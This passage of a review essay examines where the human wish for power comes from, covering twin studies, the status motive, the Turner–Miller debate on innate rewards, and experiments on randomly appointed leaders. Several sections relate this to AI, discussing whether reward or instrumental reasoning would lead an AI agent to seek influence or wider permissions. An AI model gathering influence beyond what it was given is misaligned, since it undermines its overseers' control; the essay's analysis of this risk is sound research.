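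Genes can also affect promotion through traits unrelated to wanting power. Song and colleagues found genetic correlations between holding a leadership post and risk tolerance (0.40), intelligence (0.20) and height (0.11). They also found one with self-rated health (0.32) when they used a broader measure that added managing demands. To see how selection could produce such correlations, suppose a company prefers tall managers. Identical twins are about equally tall, so the company will tend to promote both or neither, and its leadership posts will be heritable even if no employee cares about power. If the company filled the posts by lottery instead, their heritability would fall to zero, even though what people want hadn't changed.

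Twin studies could not detect a wish for power that everyone shares equally. Human beings have ten fingers because of their genes, but most people with fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is close to zero. Similarly, if evolution had given everyone an equally strong wish for power, genetic differences could not explain why some people want it more than others. Twin studies can therefore support the claim that some people inherit a stronger wish for power, but they can neither support nor refute the claim that the wish is part of human nature.

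### The case for a universal wish for status

Evidence for a shared wish has to come from elsewhere. In the main review, *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015), the psychologists Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland asked whether people want status for its own sake. By status they mean respect, admiration and voluntary deference, which are different from control over people or resources. A retired surgeon may have high status but control nobody, while a customs officer everyone dislikes can hold up a shipment for weeks. But people tend to follow the suggestions of those they defer to, so a wish for status will often lead people to gather influence.

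Anderson and colleagues used four criteria for a fundamental motive: it should affect long-term well-being and health, drive a wide range of goal-directed behaviour, not merely serve some other motive, and operate in people of all kinds. They concluded that the desire for status meets all four. People with little status tend to have lower self-esteem and worse health. People watch closely who ranks where, choose groups in which they will stand higher, and react strongly when someone threatens their standing. Belonging to a group doesn't seem to be enough for them if the group doesn't respect them. Anderson and colleagues found this pattern across cultures, sexes, ages and personalities.

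The review makes a good case that the wish for status is widespread and strong, but it is less convincing on whether people are born with it. As with the taste for power, children in nearly every society could learn to value respect because it brings them help and a larger say. The third criterion doesn't exclude this, because respect could be a conditioned reinforcer.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that foraging societies without chiefs support the idea that the wish for power is inborn, because their members work hard to remain equal. They ridicule, ignore or move away from a man who gives orders and, in extreme cases, kill him. The anthropologist Richard Lee learned that the !Kung of the Kalahari insult the meat a successful hunter brings home, complaining that the animal is thin and hardly worth carrying. They told him that a young man who kills a lot of meat comes to think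 of himself as a chief.

These customs would be unnecessary if nobody tried to dominate, so an urge to rise above others exists even where no chief has held office. That is fairly strong evidence against the idea that large organizations create the urge. But a few ambitious men in each generation could be enough to explain the customs. The !Kung themselves blame repeated success, which is closer to learning than to instinct. Nearly everyone in these societies seems to dislike being dominated, which fits the view that people care mainly about controlling their own lives. A hunter can still earn respect by being skilled, generous and modest. The evidence from these small-scale societies therefore supports a universal wish for respect better than a universal wish to command.

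### Is corruption by power a human adaptation?

AI systems have no ancestors who competed for status, so AI researchers have their own reasons to ask where the human wish for power comes from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave an evolutionary answer in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). His example is a young revolutionary who sincerely believes that the tribe's leaders are corrupt and that he would rule for everyone's good. His sincerity wins him followers. Once he rules, he enjoys power and thinks it only fair to take more wives and give his children more food. He never planned this, but men who behaved this way in the past left more descendants, who inherited the same tendencies.

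Yudkowsky concluded that people should distrust their own reasons for seizing power, even when those reasons seem altruistic. An AI would not necessarily need the same rule. He called corruption by power "a specific biological adaptation" with its own brain circuits, and thought it would not appear by itself in a well-designed AI.

The evidence for such an adaptation was thin. Yudkowsky offered a plausible story and his own experience of feeling a rush of pleasure at the thought that he could publish a one-sided account of a reporter who had treated him unfairly. He admitted that the story would need rewriting for hunter-gatherer bands, which tend to keep any one man from rising far above the rest. Some corruption also has a simpler explanation. A builder who does favours for his friends is a good friend, but if he becomes a minister and keeps doing them, he is corrupt. That would be a position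 effect and would not require a special circuit.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about humans, his conclusion about AI covers only the tendency to start using power selfishly after getting it. It doesn't address whether reward or instrumental reasoning would lead an agent to gather influence. The comparison with bleeding transistors also fits a hand-written program better than a language model, which could learn human attitudes to power in pretraining.

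### Can genes reward the thought of power?

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner questioned whether evolution could have built such a circuit. In his view, people learn most of their concepts after birth, and nothing fixes in advance which brain cells will represent a given concept. Genes set up the brain's wiring before this learning takes place, so they can't specify which cells will one day represent "gaining power" and connect a reward to them. A programmer would have the same problem writing code to find the concept "tree" inside an AI system that hasn't been trained yet.

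Turner argued that genes can't detect certain thoughts, such as thinking about seeking power or thinking that someone has higher status. But genes can connect rewards to the senses, because the nerves from the eye or the tongue arrive at predictable places, so a baby can be born liking sweetness. Turner inferred that human values grow out of fairly simple inborn rewards through learning. He later put the chance that genes directly detect several complex thoughts of this kind at about 3%.

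Turner argued that concepts need not form in roughly the same place in everyone, because people blind from birth organize their brains quite differently from sighted people. A circuit that depended on the concept "person" being in the usual location would fail in people born blind, yet they care about others as much as anyone does.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that Turner's view fits badly with behaviour genetics. Political values are about 40% heritable, and a review of twin studies covering nearly 18,000 human traits found an average of 49%. The heritability of behaviour also tends to rise as people grow up, whereas Miller would expect it to fall if experience filled in a nearly blank slate. He added that genes build spines and retinas without having access to a finished one. He attributed our failure to see how they could also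 build a fear of death or a taste for power more to our limited imagination than to limits on what genes can do.

The heritability figures don't refute Turner. Steven Byrnes, whose account of learning in the brain had influenced Turner's, argued in the discussion of Miller's essay that people born with somewhat different inborn rewards will learn different values, so learned values can be heritable. He gave the example of a child who has an inborn leaning towards authoritarian ideas but has never heard one. When she meets such ideas as an adult, they appeal to her. This also explains why heritability rises with age, since people need time to find what suits them.

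The same reasoning applies to influence. Suppose the purchasing manager and her identical twin both find approval unusually rewarding. One works in a company and the other in a hospital, and each learns that people approve of her when she runs things. Both end up in charge of large departments. In a twin study they would count as evidence for genes, although both learned to seek influence because it was rewarded. So a trait may be both heritable and learned. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, wrote in the same discussion that he expected genes to explain about half of the variation in a typical trait.

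Miller's comparison with spines is weaker than it looks. Genes can build a spine because cells in an embryo signal their positions to their neighbours. A concept gets its meaning from what a person has experienced, and young children don't have the concept of death. But Miller is right that evolution has often solved problems that look impossible, and Turner's argument rules out only direct wiring.

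Other commenters described two indirect routes. The first uses signals from the body. Older parts of the brain controlled fear, hunger and sexual arousal long before humans had abstract concepts, and the newer parts learn to predict these states. When a person learns what a weapon is, the concept becomes tied to fear because weapons predict fear, so genes don't have to specify where the concept is in the brain. The second route uses a rough early stand-in for a learned concept. A newly hatched chick has a simple detector for large moving things nearby, which are normally its parents. The detector guides the chick's attention until it has learned to recognize them. If a human is there instead, the chick follows the human.

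Turner accepted that imprinting happens but pointed out that it depends on things a chick can see. He asked what cue could stand in for something as abstract as another person's cheating. For power, plausible cues include other people's lowered eyes, soft voices and quick compliance. A small child can see or hear all of these, and genes might make them pleasant. If so, people should be as easy to fool as chicks are, and should enjoy deference even from actors they know are paid for it. Nobody in this debate offered a test of this.

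These cues can't have directly caused the purchases in the Power Game, because the players never saw or heard the stranger whose earnings they controlled. Either learning had extended an inborn liking for deference to control in general, or the liking for control was entirely learned. Turner's argument therefore makes an inborn wish for power as such unlikely, but it is compatible with a universal status motive that begins as a liking for a few signs of respect. Nothing in the twin studies or in Anderson and colleagues' review requires a broader inborn motive.

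The limit Turner described applies much less to AI training. Genes have to specify rewards before the brain has learned anything, but a developer can have a person or another AI system read what an agent did and then decide on the reward. That grader can recognize a request for wider permissions as an attempt to gain control, and reward or penalize it. So training can reward influence-seeking directly, which evolution could never do if Turner is right.

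## Who rises: studies that measured people before they had power

In the Minnesota twin study, the men who liked to lead had also held more leadership posts. But Arvey and colleagues asked about both when the men were around 37, so they could have come to like leading by holding the posts.

In the earlier example of a company with 100 managers, promotion favoured ambition, so the promoted managers averaged 5.14 for influence-seeking, compared with 4 for all the candidates. If another company chose leaders at random and each then gained 1.14 points in office, its leaders would also average 5.14. A survey of leaders, however large, could not distinguish the two companies.

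Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring people before they have any power and waiting to see who rises. A questionnaire someone filled out as a student can't reflect the effects of a position she got a decade later. But her answers can still reflect earlier learning, and they may be correlated with other advantages, such as well-connected parents. These studies therefore test whether organizations select people with a certain trait, but provide little evidence about where the trait came from.

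### From the classroom to the office

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage*, followed up former students of American universities. Anderson also led the review of the status motive. The students had filled in personality questionnaires for extra course credit, most of them in the early 2000s. In 2018, about 14 years later on average, the researchers traced them and asked how much power they had at work.

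The researchers focused on disagreeableness and extraversion. Disagreeable people tend to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, while extraverted people tend to be sociable, energetic and assertive. In the first study, 457 former students reported how much influence they had over important decisions, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they ranked in their organization. The second study covered another 214 people and also collected ratings of them from 540 coworkers. The researchers registered their analysis plans for both studies in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever result looks best.

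Extraverted students went on to gain more power. A student one standard deviation above average in extraversion (higher than about 84% of the others) later had about a quarter of a standard deviation more power than average (0.25 in the first study and 0.24 in the second). That would be more power than roughly 60% of them had. Disagreeable students gained almost no advantage. Their estimates were 0.045 and 0.020, and neither differed reliably from zero. In the first study, the 95% confidence interval for disagreeableness ran from −0.04 to 0.14, so a small advantage is possible, but even 0.14 is below the lowest plausible figure for extraversion, 0.16.

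Extraversion's effect of a quarter of a standard deviation accounts for only about 6% of the differences in power, but it still changes who is at the top. If both scores follow a bell curve, the most powerful tenth of people would be 0.44 standard deviations more extraverted than average. They would be only 0.08 standard deviations more disagreeable, using the higher of the two estimates.

Anderson and colleagues also looked for circumstances in which being disagreeable might help people gain power. They found no reliable advantage for men or women, in large or small organizations, or for people who were only moderately disagreeable. The most obvious place to expect an advantage was an organization whose employees described it as harsh, selfish and political. Disagreeable people did slightly better there, but the difference could have been due to chance (0.07 in the first study, with an interval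 from −0.01 to 0.16).

Only about a third of the people the researchers contacted for the first study replied, although their personalities had not differed from those of the people who didn't reply. The researchers also left out anyone in an organization with fewer than five employees. If disagreeable people more often fall out with their bosses and end up working for themselves, the study would have missed some of the failures and made disagreeableness look less harmful than it is.

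### Why aggression didn't pay

In the second study, participants and their coworkers also rated the participants' behaviour at work. The table shows how four kinds of behaviour correlated with power in 2018 and with the two traits measured years earlier.

| Behaviour at work | Power in 2018 | Earlier extraversion | Earlier disagreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, such as intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
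| Political, such as building alliances with influential people | 0.49 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| Communal, such as caring about others' well-being | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Competent, such as being highly effective at the job | 0.45 | 0.28 | −0.11 |

All four kinds of behaviour were associated with more power, and extraverted people did more of all four. Disagreeable people were more aggressive but less generous. Their slightly lower scores for political and competent behaviour could be due to chance. Anderson and colleagues estimated that, for a person one standard deviation above average in disagreeableness, aggression raised power by 0.11 standard deviations and the lack of generosity lowered it by 0.16, so the two effects roughly cancel out. The gain from aggression is larger than you would expect from the correlations in the table because the calculation compares people who were equally generous.

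This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the main result. The researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time, so this part of the study, unlike the rest, can't show which came first. A department head can intimidate people because of her position, and it is easier to build alliances with influential people from an office near theirs. The participants also named the coworkers who rated them, and bullies may have left out the people they bullied.

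Anderson and colleagues suggest that power may have made nasty bosses that way, since nastiness doesn't seem to have got them the job. But when participants answered the personality questions again in 2018, disagreeable people still had no more power than others. If power had made many people selfish and combative, the powerful should have scored as more disagreeable. Perhaps power changes how people treat their subordinates without changing how they describe themselves, which would fit the link between power and aggressive behaviour. Either way, these two studies are poor evidence that power makes people worse.

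They are also poor evidence about ambition. A disagreeable person may snap at colleagues because he wants to be left alone, and never apply for a promotion. The purchasing manager with forty staff may be warm and generous but still determined to have fifty. Extraversion is a little closer to ambition because it includes assertiveness, but it also includes sociability and energy, either of which could get someone promoted who never particularly wanted to be in charge. Building alliances with influential people is the nearest thing in the table to influence-seeking, and it had the strongest correlation with power, but the researchers measured it only in 2018.

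### The stories of AT&T managers

The study closest to a test of ambition is a 1982 analysis by David McClelland and Richard Boyatzis of managers at AT&T, the American telephone company. The managers had written short stories about pictures when they joined. McClelland believed that people can't report their deeper motives accurately, so he inferred them from what people write about. A story in which a man sets out to impress or control others raises the writer's score for need for power, while one about friends making up after a quarrel raises the score for need for affiliation, the wish for close, friendly relationships. A third score, activity inhibition, is supposed to measure self-restraint, and coders usually obtain it by counting how often the writer uses the word "not".

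McClelland expected the best managers to have a high need for power, high inhibition and a low need for affiliation, meaning that they would enjoy having influence, use it with restraint and not worry too much about being liked. *Need for Affiliation as a Motivational Add-On for Leadership Behaviors and Managerial Success* (Steinmann, Ötting and Maier, 2016) reports that managers with this "leadership motive pattern" had reached significantly higher levels than the others after both eight and sixteen years.

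The result did not extend to technical managers, such as those responsible for engineering. According to Steinmann and colleagues, the need for achievement (a wish to excel and improve one's skills) helped people get promoted only in technical or lower-level posts, where promotion depends more on a person's own work than on leading others. This fits the selection explanation, because a company that promotes its best engineers will fill its engineering management with people who like engineering, whether or not they want power.

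The managers wrote their stories before the promotions, so the promotions can't have produced the motives in them. That makes the AT&T study better evidence for selection than any survey of people already in charge. But it doesn't isolate the wish for power, because the pattern also required restraint and a weaker concern for friendship. If the group with the pattern did better, any of the three could have been responsible. The researchers also used fixed cut-offs to decide who had the pattern, which treats someone just below the line like someone far below it.

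The AT&T managers were all men. The World Database of Happiness's entry *Study Bray & Howard (1980)* lists 422 managers in the company's long-running study, which began in 1956, and a dropout rate of 37% by the last wave. If ambitious men were more likely than others to quit when the company passed them over, the ambitious men who remained would mostly be the successful ones, and the study would overstate how much ambition helped men rise.

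Later studies have not settled the matter. *The power motive and managerial success in a professionally oriented service industry organization* (Cornelius and Lane, 1984) covered 39 managers in a company that taught foreign languages. Those with the pattern tended to have more important postings, but they didn't perform better, and their staff's morale was no higher. *Motives relate to cooperation in social dilemmas but have an inconsistent association with leadership evaluation* (Wolff and Keith, 2019) listed 26 samples, with 2,495 participants, in which researchers had related the motives in leaders' stories to leadership. Wolff and Keith could draw no overall conclusion, partly because the studies had used ten different ways of scoring the power motive and its combinations. The supposed advantage of a low need for affiliation has the least support. Almost all the later results contradicted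 it or were inconsistent, including those from a reanalysis of the original sample. In Steinmann and colleagues' study of 70 leaders, power-motivated leaders with a high need for achievement reported more successful careers if they also had a high need for affiliation.

Many of these studies, however, tested whether power-motivated people make good leaders. The selection explanation depends only on whether they become leaders. An organization could keep promoting people who want power even if they were mediocre at using it, and the results from the language company look a bit like that. So the mixed record doesn't refute the AT&T result on promotion, but it leaves that result depending heavily on one company in the mid-twentieth century.

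### Rising among people who know you

*Evidence of Non-Corresponsive Causal Relationships Between Personality Traits and Social Power Over Time* covers a shorter period but measures power much better. It describes a year in four fraternities and three sororities, the residential social clubs of American universities. Members rated how much influence other members had. The typical participant received 33 ratings in the first year and 42 in the second, so no one's standing depended on their own opinion or on a few friends. Of the 364 students who started, 181 completed the second survey.

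The students also rated themselves and one another on 59 adjectives. Research assistants had judged how "agentic" each adjective was (how far it describes someone who pursues her own goals) and how "communal" it was (how far it describes someone oriented towards other people). "Energetic" and "assertive" were among the most agentic, and "cooperative" and "kind" were among the most communal. Each participant got a score for how well her ratings matched each list.

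At any one time, the more agentic members had more influence. More communal members did too, but not when compared with members who were equally agentic. From a single survey, it would have seemed that assertiveness brings influence and kindness makes no difference.

The results were different for changes in influence over the year. Among members who started the year with the same amount of influence, communal members gained more, whether the researchers used members' general self-descriptions, their self-descriptions within the club, or their peers' ratings (correlations of at least 0.19). Agentic members gained more only by their peers' ratings (0.18), and that advantage nearly vanished (0.03) among members who were equally communal.

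Power may also have made members more assertive. Those with more influence at the start were later rated, by themselves or their peers, as more persuasive, dominant and talkative, and less shy. This would be learning or a position effect, but the evidence is weak. In the overall scores, the change appeared only in how members saw themselves within the club, and only after the researchers adjusted for both earlier scores (0.17). Agentic and communal scores also had correlations of about 0.8, which makes their effects hard to separate with 181 people.

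The studies' different starting points may explain why this result seems to contradict the 14-year studies, in which an assertive trait predicted power and a lack of warmth made no difference. Anderson and colleagues measured people before they joined their organizations, so their estimate includes the period when nobody knew the newcomer. Most of the club members had known each other for months or years when the study began. Assertive people may gain influence early, by speaking first and most, and then keep it. Later gains could go to people whom the others have come to trust. The members' influence in the two years correlated at 0.58, so an early lead would tend to last but could be lost.

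Power in a fraternity comes from peers, who have to live with the result, while in a company it mostly comes from superiors, who may promote a charming bully and never experience the bullying. For that reason, the researchers doubted how far their results apply to workplaces.

Research on narcissism fits this account of early and late gains. Narcissists think highly of themselves and want others to agree, so narcissism is closer to a wish for status than disagreeableness is. A 2015 meta-analysis by Emily Grijalva and colleagues found that narcissists were somewhat more likely to emerge as leaders but were no more effective on average. Their advantage seemed to come from their extraversion, which agrees with the 14-year studies. A later meta-analysis by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé found that psychopathy had an even weaker link with becoming a leader. Many studies of who emerges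 as leader put strangers together for about an hour, which suits narcissists. When Delroy Paulhus followed student groups over several weeks in the 1990s, members found the narcissists warm at first but liked them less over time.

### Putting oneself forward and being chosen

If ambitious people do rise more often, organizations needn't prefer them. Most posts go to someone who asked for them. A person's chance of getting a post is

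$$P(\text{gets the post}) = P(\text{applies}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{applies})$$

where the last term is the chance that the organization picks her once she has applied. In the example company, 30% of the managers with high scores for influence-seeking got promoted, and 10% of those with low scores. The company may have considered all of them and preferred the ambitious. Or 60% of the ambitious managers may have applied and only 20% of the others, and the company may have picked half the applicants from each group without caring about ambition at all. The result is the same fourteen promotions.

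How ambitious people rise matters to anyone who wants fewer power-seekers at the top. If they rise because they apply more often, the company could close the gap by considering everyone, whether or not they apply. That would change nothing if the people choosing prefer ambitious candidates. Drawing lots among the whole staff would remove both the application and the choice.

*Perceptions of Leadership in Undergraduate Fraternal Organizations* (Harms, Woods and colleagues, 2006) compared formal office with informal influence in fraternities and sororities. Dominant members and those who hoped for power were more likely to hold office, while agreeable and conscientious members tended to have more informal influence. This would make sense if people have to seek office but others give them informal influence without their asking. However, the study compared members at only one point in time,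 so holding office may have encouraged the hope for power.

Other people may also favour those who want power. In *Up to You and up to Them*, Palanović, Trojak and Galić (2026) asked 349 management students about their motives and had fellow students rate each student. Those with a stronger power motive received higher ratings for leadership potential. The achievement motive predicted these ratings equally well and was also associated with a reputation for being trustworthy and competent.

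Wolff and Keith had 201 people play a version of the board game Settlers of Catan in which players can expand faster by using oil but risk spills that damage the island for everyone. Players who wanted power in order to feel superior caused more spills, but their groups did not rate them as worse leaders for it. Players tended to see selfish members as taking the lead, which raised those members' ratings slightly. So groups may not seek out people who want to dominate, but they don't reliably screen them out, at least after a 75-minute game among near-strangers.

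Researchers can test what draws people to apply for a post by varying how they describe it to potential candidates. Gulzar and Khan (2025) did this with elected office in Pakistan in *Good Politicians*. J-PAL's summary, *Motivating Citizens to Seek Political Office in Pakistan*, gives the sample as about 9,310 men in 192 villages. An early account of the project, *Politicians* (Gulzar, 2015), describes one-to-one meetings with randomly selected villagers and training sessions open to the whole village. Some people heard about the private benefits of office, such as respect and influence, while others heard that a politician can provide services to the community.

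Men who heard about helping others were more likely to run and to win than men who heard the first message. If people ran mainly because they wanted influence, the first message should have produced more candidates. A year later, policy was also closer to what citizens wanted where Gulzar and Khan had stressed service, although the effects appeared only under some of the experiment's conditions.

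This doesn't show that voters preferred the public-spirited candidates, because more of them would win if more stood, even if each had the same chance as before. The experiment compared the two messages with each other, so it's also unclear whether talk of service encouraged people to stand or talk of status put them off. Talk of status might put off even a man who would enjoy being important, if he doesn't want his neighbours to think that's why he is standing. And someone who runs to get a road built is still seeking influence, as a means to that end. But the experiment does show that the supply of candidates isn't a fixed group of people who crave status, because the same villages produced different politicians depending on what people had heard the job was for.

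## Leaders appointed at random, by test, or by both

Studies that follow people as they are promoted show how leaders differed from others before they had power, but not what power then does to them. To find that out, researchers can assign leaders at random. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) did this with students at a Swiss business school. *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) compared leaders picked by lot with leaders who had won a test.

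These experiments measure whether leaders use power selfishly, not whether they pursue more of it. No leader could ask for more followers or give up money to stay in charge. The experiments are still useful here because they show how much of a leader's behaviour can come from holding the position alone, without ambition or experience.

### One decision with more or less power

In Bendahan and colleagues' first study, 478 students took part during class, and a random draw made 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide money with followers, who sat in the same room but didn't know who their leader was. The researchers defined power as having more people to decide for and more ways to decide, so they randomly gave each leader one or three followers and three or four options. The table shows the payoffs in points, with 100 points worth $5.60.

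| Option | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Equal | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very selfish (only for leaders with four options) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

The leaders saw only neutral labels such as "option 3". The selfish option gives the leader 50 points more than the default and the followers 60 fewer between them. The very selfish option gives the leader 150 more and the followers 180 fewer. Both options therefore reduce the group's total, and by the same proportion however much power the leader has.

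Leaders with one follower and three options had a predicted 39% chance of choosing selfishly. The predicted chance was 61% with three followers, 59% with a fourth option, and 78% with both.

Selection can't explain this, because a random draw decided who led and how much power they had. Learning can't easily explain it either, because the session took about 15 minutes and the leaders decided only once, before the role had brought them any reward. The remaining possibilities are that power changed the leaders almost at once, or that they stayed the same and responded to different options, which would be a position effect.

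Bendahan and colleagues preferred the idea that power changes people, and wrote it as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, a leader's satisfaction is

$$U(x) = L + g x - \theta(p)\,\max(x-n,\,0)$$

Here $x$ is how far she tilts the division in her own favour, $L$ is what she would earn without tilting it, and $g$ is her gain from each step. The number $n$ is the largest tilt that other people consider acceptable. Beyond it, each step causes her discomfort $\theta$, which depends on her power, $p$. If $\theta$ is greater than $g$, she stops at $n$. Bendahan and colleagues assumed that $\theta$ falls as power rises, because earlier experiments had suggested that powerful people pay less attention to others. Once $\theta$ is below $g$, she takes as much as the options allow.

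The results of the first study fit this formula, but they don't test the assumption about $\theta$, because nobody measured the leaders' discomfort.

### Leaders who broke their own standard

The second study gave leaders time to change. Before anyone knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked the students which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81% named the default, 16% the equal division and 3% the selfish option. The researchers told everyone the results and then appointed 168 leaders, who each made 15 decisions in three stages of five.

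All leaders began with one follower and three options, and 96 of them kept these throughout. The other 72, chosen at random, received two more followers in the second stage and a very selfish option in the third. The stakes were considerable for students, as leaders earned $59 on average and at most $98.

Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option. Keeping to that standard cost them $1 a round. Among the leaders who had said this, 46.8% of those with low power kept to it throughout the last two stages, compared with 19.4% of those with high power. More than half of the low-power leaders therefore broke their own standard at least once, even though they had received no additional power.

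Part of the difference was there from the start. In the first stage, when all the leaders had the same power, those who would later receive more already chose selfishly slightly more often (a correlation of 0.17), presumably by chance in the draw. Looking at how each group changed is therefore safer. The table shows the predicted chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage, or in none of them.

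| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High power, selfish in all five rounds | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Low power, selfish in all five rounds | 14% | 13% | 15% |
| High power, selfish in no round | 40% | 34% | 22% |
| Low power, selfish in no round | 50% | 51% | 49% |

The high-power leaders became more selfish, but mostly in the third stage, when the very selfish option became available. Having two more followers made a smaller difference, which could have been due to chance.

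The low-power leaders hardly changed over 15 decisions, so repetition alone doesn't seem to make people selfish. Learning from results is also unlikely to explain why the high-power leaders changed. They knew what each option paid, but they got no feedback on any decision until all the games were over, so they weren't responding to money received or to followers' thanks or blame. But an experiment without feedback can't show that learning is unimportant elsewhere, such as in offices, where managers see the results of their decisions every day.

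### Honesty and testosterone

Several weeks before the second study, the students filled in a personality questionnaire that included an honesty scale. Those who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but once they had more power, their selfish choices increased about as much as other students'. Students who had kept all the money in an earlier game, instead of sharing it with a partner who had trusted them, made more selfish choices at the start. Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that power affected these students more than others.

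An organization that promotes honest people would therefore probably get better behaviour at first, but it couldn't rely on their honesty to withstand a larger temptation. People also reported their own honesty, and some may have answered dishonestly.

The researchers also measured testosterone in the students' saliva. Power's effect on the growth of selfish choices was more than twice as large for leaders whose testosterone was one standard deviation above average as for leaders one standard deviation below. Power still had an effect on leaders with low testosterone.

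Testosterone levels are partly heritable, so this finding is the closest either experiment comes to evidence about an inborn trait. But the experiment randomly assigned power, not testosterone, so leaders with high testosterone may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways. The men also averaged more than five times as much testosterone as the women, so comparing high and low levels largely means comparing men with women. Bendahan and colleagues adjusted for sex and found that the same pattern described both sexes adequately, but the finding still needs replication. Even if replicated, it would show only that biology affects how people use power once they have it.

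### Would an unchanged person choose differently?

To see whether power changed the leaders, suppose a leader whose character stays exactly the same, and who judges an unfair choice by what it does to each person it affects. With one follower, the selfish option takes 60 points from that person. With three, it takes only 20 from each. If the leader weighs every point that a follower loses $c$ times as heavily as a point she gains, she will choose selfishly when

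$$50 > 60c \ \text{ (one follower)} \qquad\qquad 50 > 20c \ \text{ (three followers)}$$

So she chooses selfishly with one follower only if $c$ is below 0.83, but with three followers if $c$ is below 2.5. A leader with a $c$ of 1.5 is considerate by most standards, since she cares more about her follower's money than her own. She would refuse the selfish option with one follower but accept it with three, even though her $c$ is the same.

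Bendahan and colleagues acknowledged this problem but replied that the same thing happens outside the laboratory, where a politician who raids the treasury takes very little from each taxpayer. They also pointed out that taking the full 60 points from each follower would have meant raising the leader's gain to keep the proportions the same, and she would then have been responding to the money. Both replies are reasonable defences of the design, but the taxpayer example describes an effect of the position, since many ordinary people might do the same if they had access to the treasury.

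Many people seem to judge harm this way. VoxEU's *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off*, the economists' summary of their own experiment, reports that around 65% of participants ignored the size of an affected group in some way. About a quarter of those who shared most generously with one poor recipient took the maximum from other people once the costs were large and spread among many, and they didn't have to become less generous to do so.

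The fourth option has an even simpler explanation, since it pays the leader three times as much. In the first study, the selfish option was worth an extra $2.80 and the very selfish one $8.40, so someone who would feel $5 worth of guilt about any unfair choice would refuse the smaller sum and take the larger one. If honest people feel more guilt, fewer of them will give in at first, but a large enough payment will still tempt some of them, which is roughly what happened in the second study.

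The fourth option is even more tempting for leaders with three followers. It takes 60 points from each follower, the same amount the ordinary selfish option takes from a single follower, but gives the leader 150 points instead of 50. The leaders with the most power could therefore earn three times as much for the same harm to any one person, so we would expect them to have chosen selfishly more often.

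Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the first study's design with 149 leaders at another European university (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019). The table compares the shares of leaders who chose selfishly. Bendahan and colleagues' figures are predictions from a statistical model, while the later study's are simple counts.

| Power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
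| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% (10 of 42) |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% (9 of 34) |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% (23 of 43) |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% (14 of 30) |

The additional option again made a large difference, but the additional followers made almost none. The second result counts against the claim that having power over more people makes leaders selfish. It also counts against the idea that leaders always find it easier to harm people a little at a time, since the later leaders had the same chance to spread the harm and didn't take it more often. Only the better-paid option had an effect in all three studies, and that effect doesn't require any change in the leaders' character.

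The other options on the list may also affect what leaders choose. A division of 270 to 130 may seem moderate when the list also includes 370 to 10. Among leaders with one follower in Giurge and colleagues' study, 14 of 43 chose the ordinary selfish option when a more selfish one was available, compared with 10 of 42 when it was the most selfish option. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the 14 do not include the nine leaders who chose the very selfish option.

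Giurge and colleagues also had the leaders judge three moral dilemmas after they had learned their role but before they divided the money. The dilemmas were unrelated to that decision, such as whether a doctor should give a suffering patient an overdose. The researchers scored how much weight each leader gave to general principles such as justice. Leaders with three followers scored about 6 points lower than leaders with one, on a scale from 0 to 100 with an average of 39. This looks more like a change in the person than a response to the payoffs, because the number of followers shouldn't affect anyone's view of the doctor.

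However, this was only a change in how people answered a questionnaire, it was only a few minutes old, and these leaders were no more selfish overall. An exploratory analysis suggested that weaker moral reasoning led to slightly more selfish choices, but that result depended on which participants and adjustments the researchers included. The evidence that power changed how the leaders thought is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changed their choices.

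Bendahan and colleagues proposed a better test, which would give the leader additional followers and options elsewhere but keep her options for her first follower exactly the same. If she then treated the first follower worse, more tempting payoffs couldn't be the reason. Researchers could also take the power away in a fourth stage and see whether she went back to her earlier choices.

Bendahan and colleagues recommended limiting leaders' discretion, which would help whether or not the position is the cause. If it is, replacing the leader won't help, because her successor will have the same options.

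### Winning by test or by lot

Berger and colleagues asked whether the way leaders are chosen matters. They suspected that winning a competition emboldens people who already think too highly of themselves, as some chief executives do, and that knowing luck played a part would restrain them.

In an experiment in Zurich, 864 students were divided into 144 groups of six. Everyone answered 30 general-knowledge questions under time pressure, such as naming the capital of Vietnam. In a third of the groups, the person with the highest score became the leader. In another third, a lottery chose one of the six. In the remaining third, a lottery chose one of the three highest scorers. Each group knew how its leader would be chosen, and each leader then divided money between themselves and the other five members.

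Each option gave leaders the same amount as it had given leaders with one follower in Bendahan and colleagues' first study, but five people now bore the losses. A leader who chose the selfish option gained 50 points, and the group's other members lost 300 in total, or 60 each. The very selfish option gave her 150 points, and the others lost 900 in total. Even so, 29 of the 144 leaders chose the very selfish option, and another 13 chose the selfish one.

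That makes 29% in all, far below the 78% among Bendahan and colleagues' most powerful leaders, even though Berger and colleagues' leaders had more followers and just as many options. Each of their followers stood to lose more, which may well explain much of the difference. If so, this is further evidence that leaders respond to payoffs and not to power as such. But Berger and colleagues also announced beforehand how each group thought its leader should divide the money, which may have restrained some leaders.

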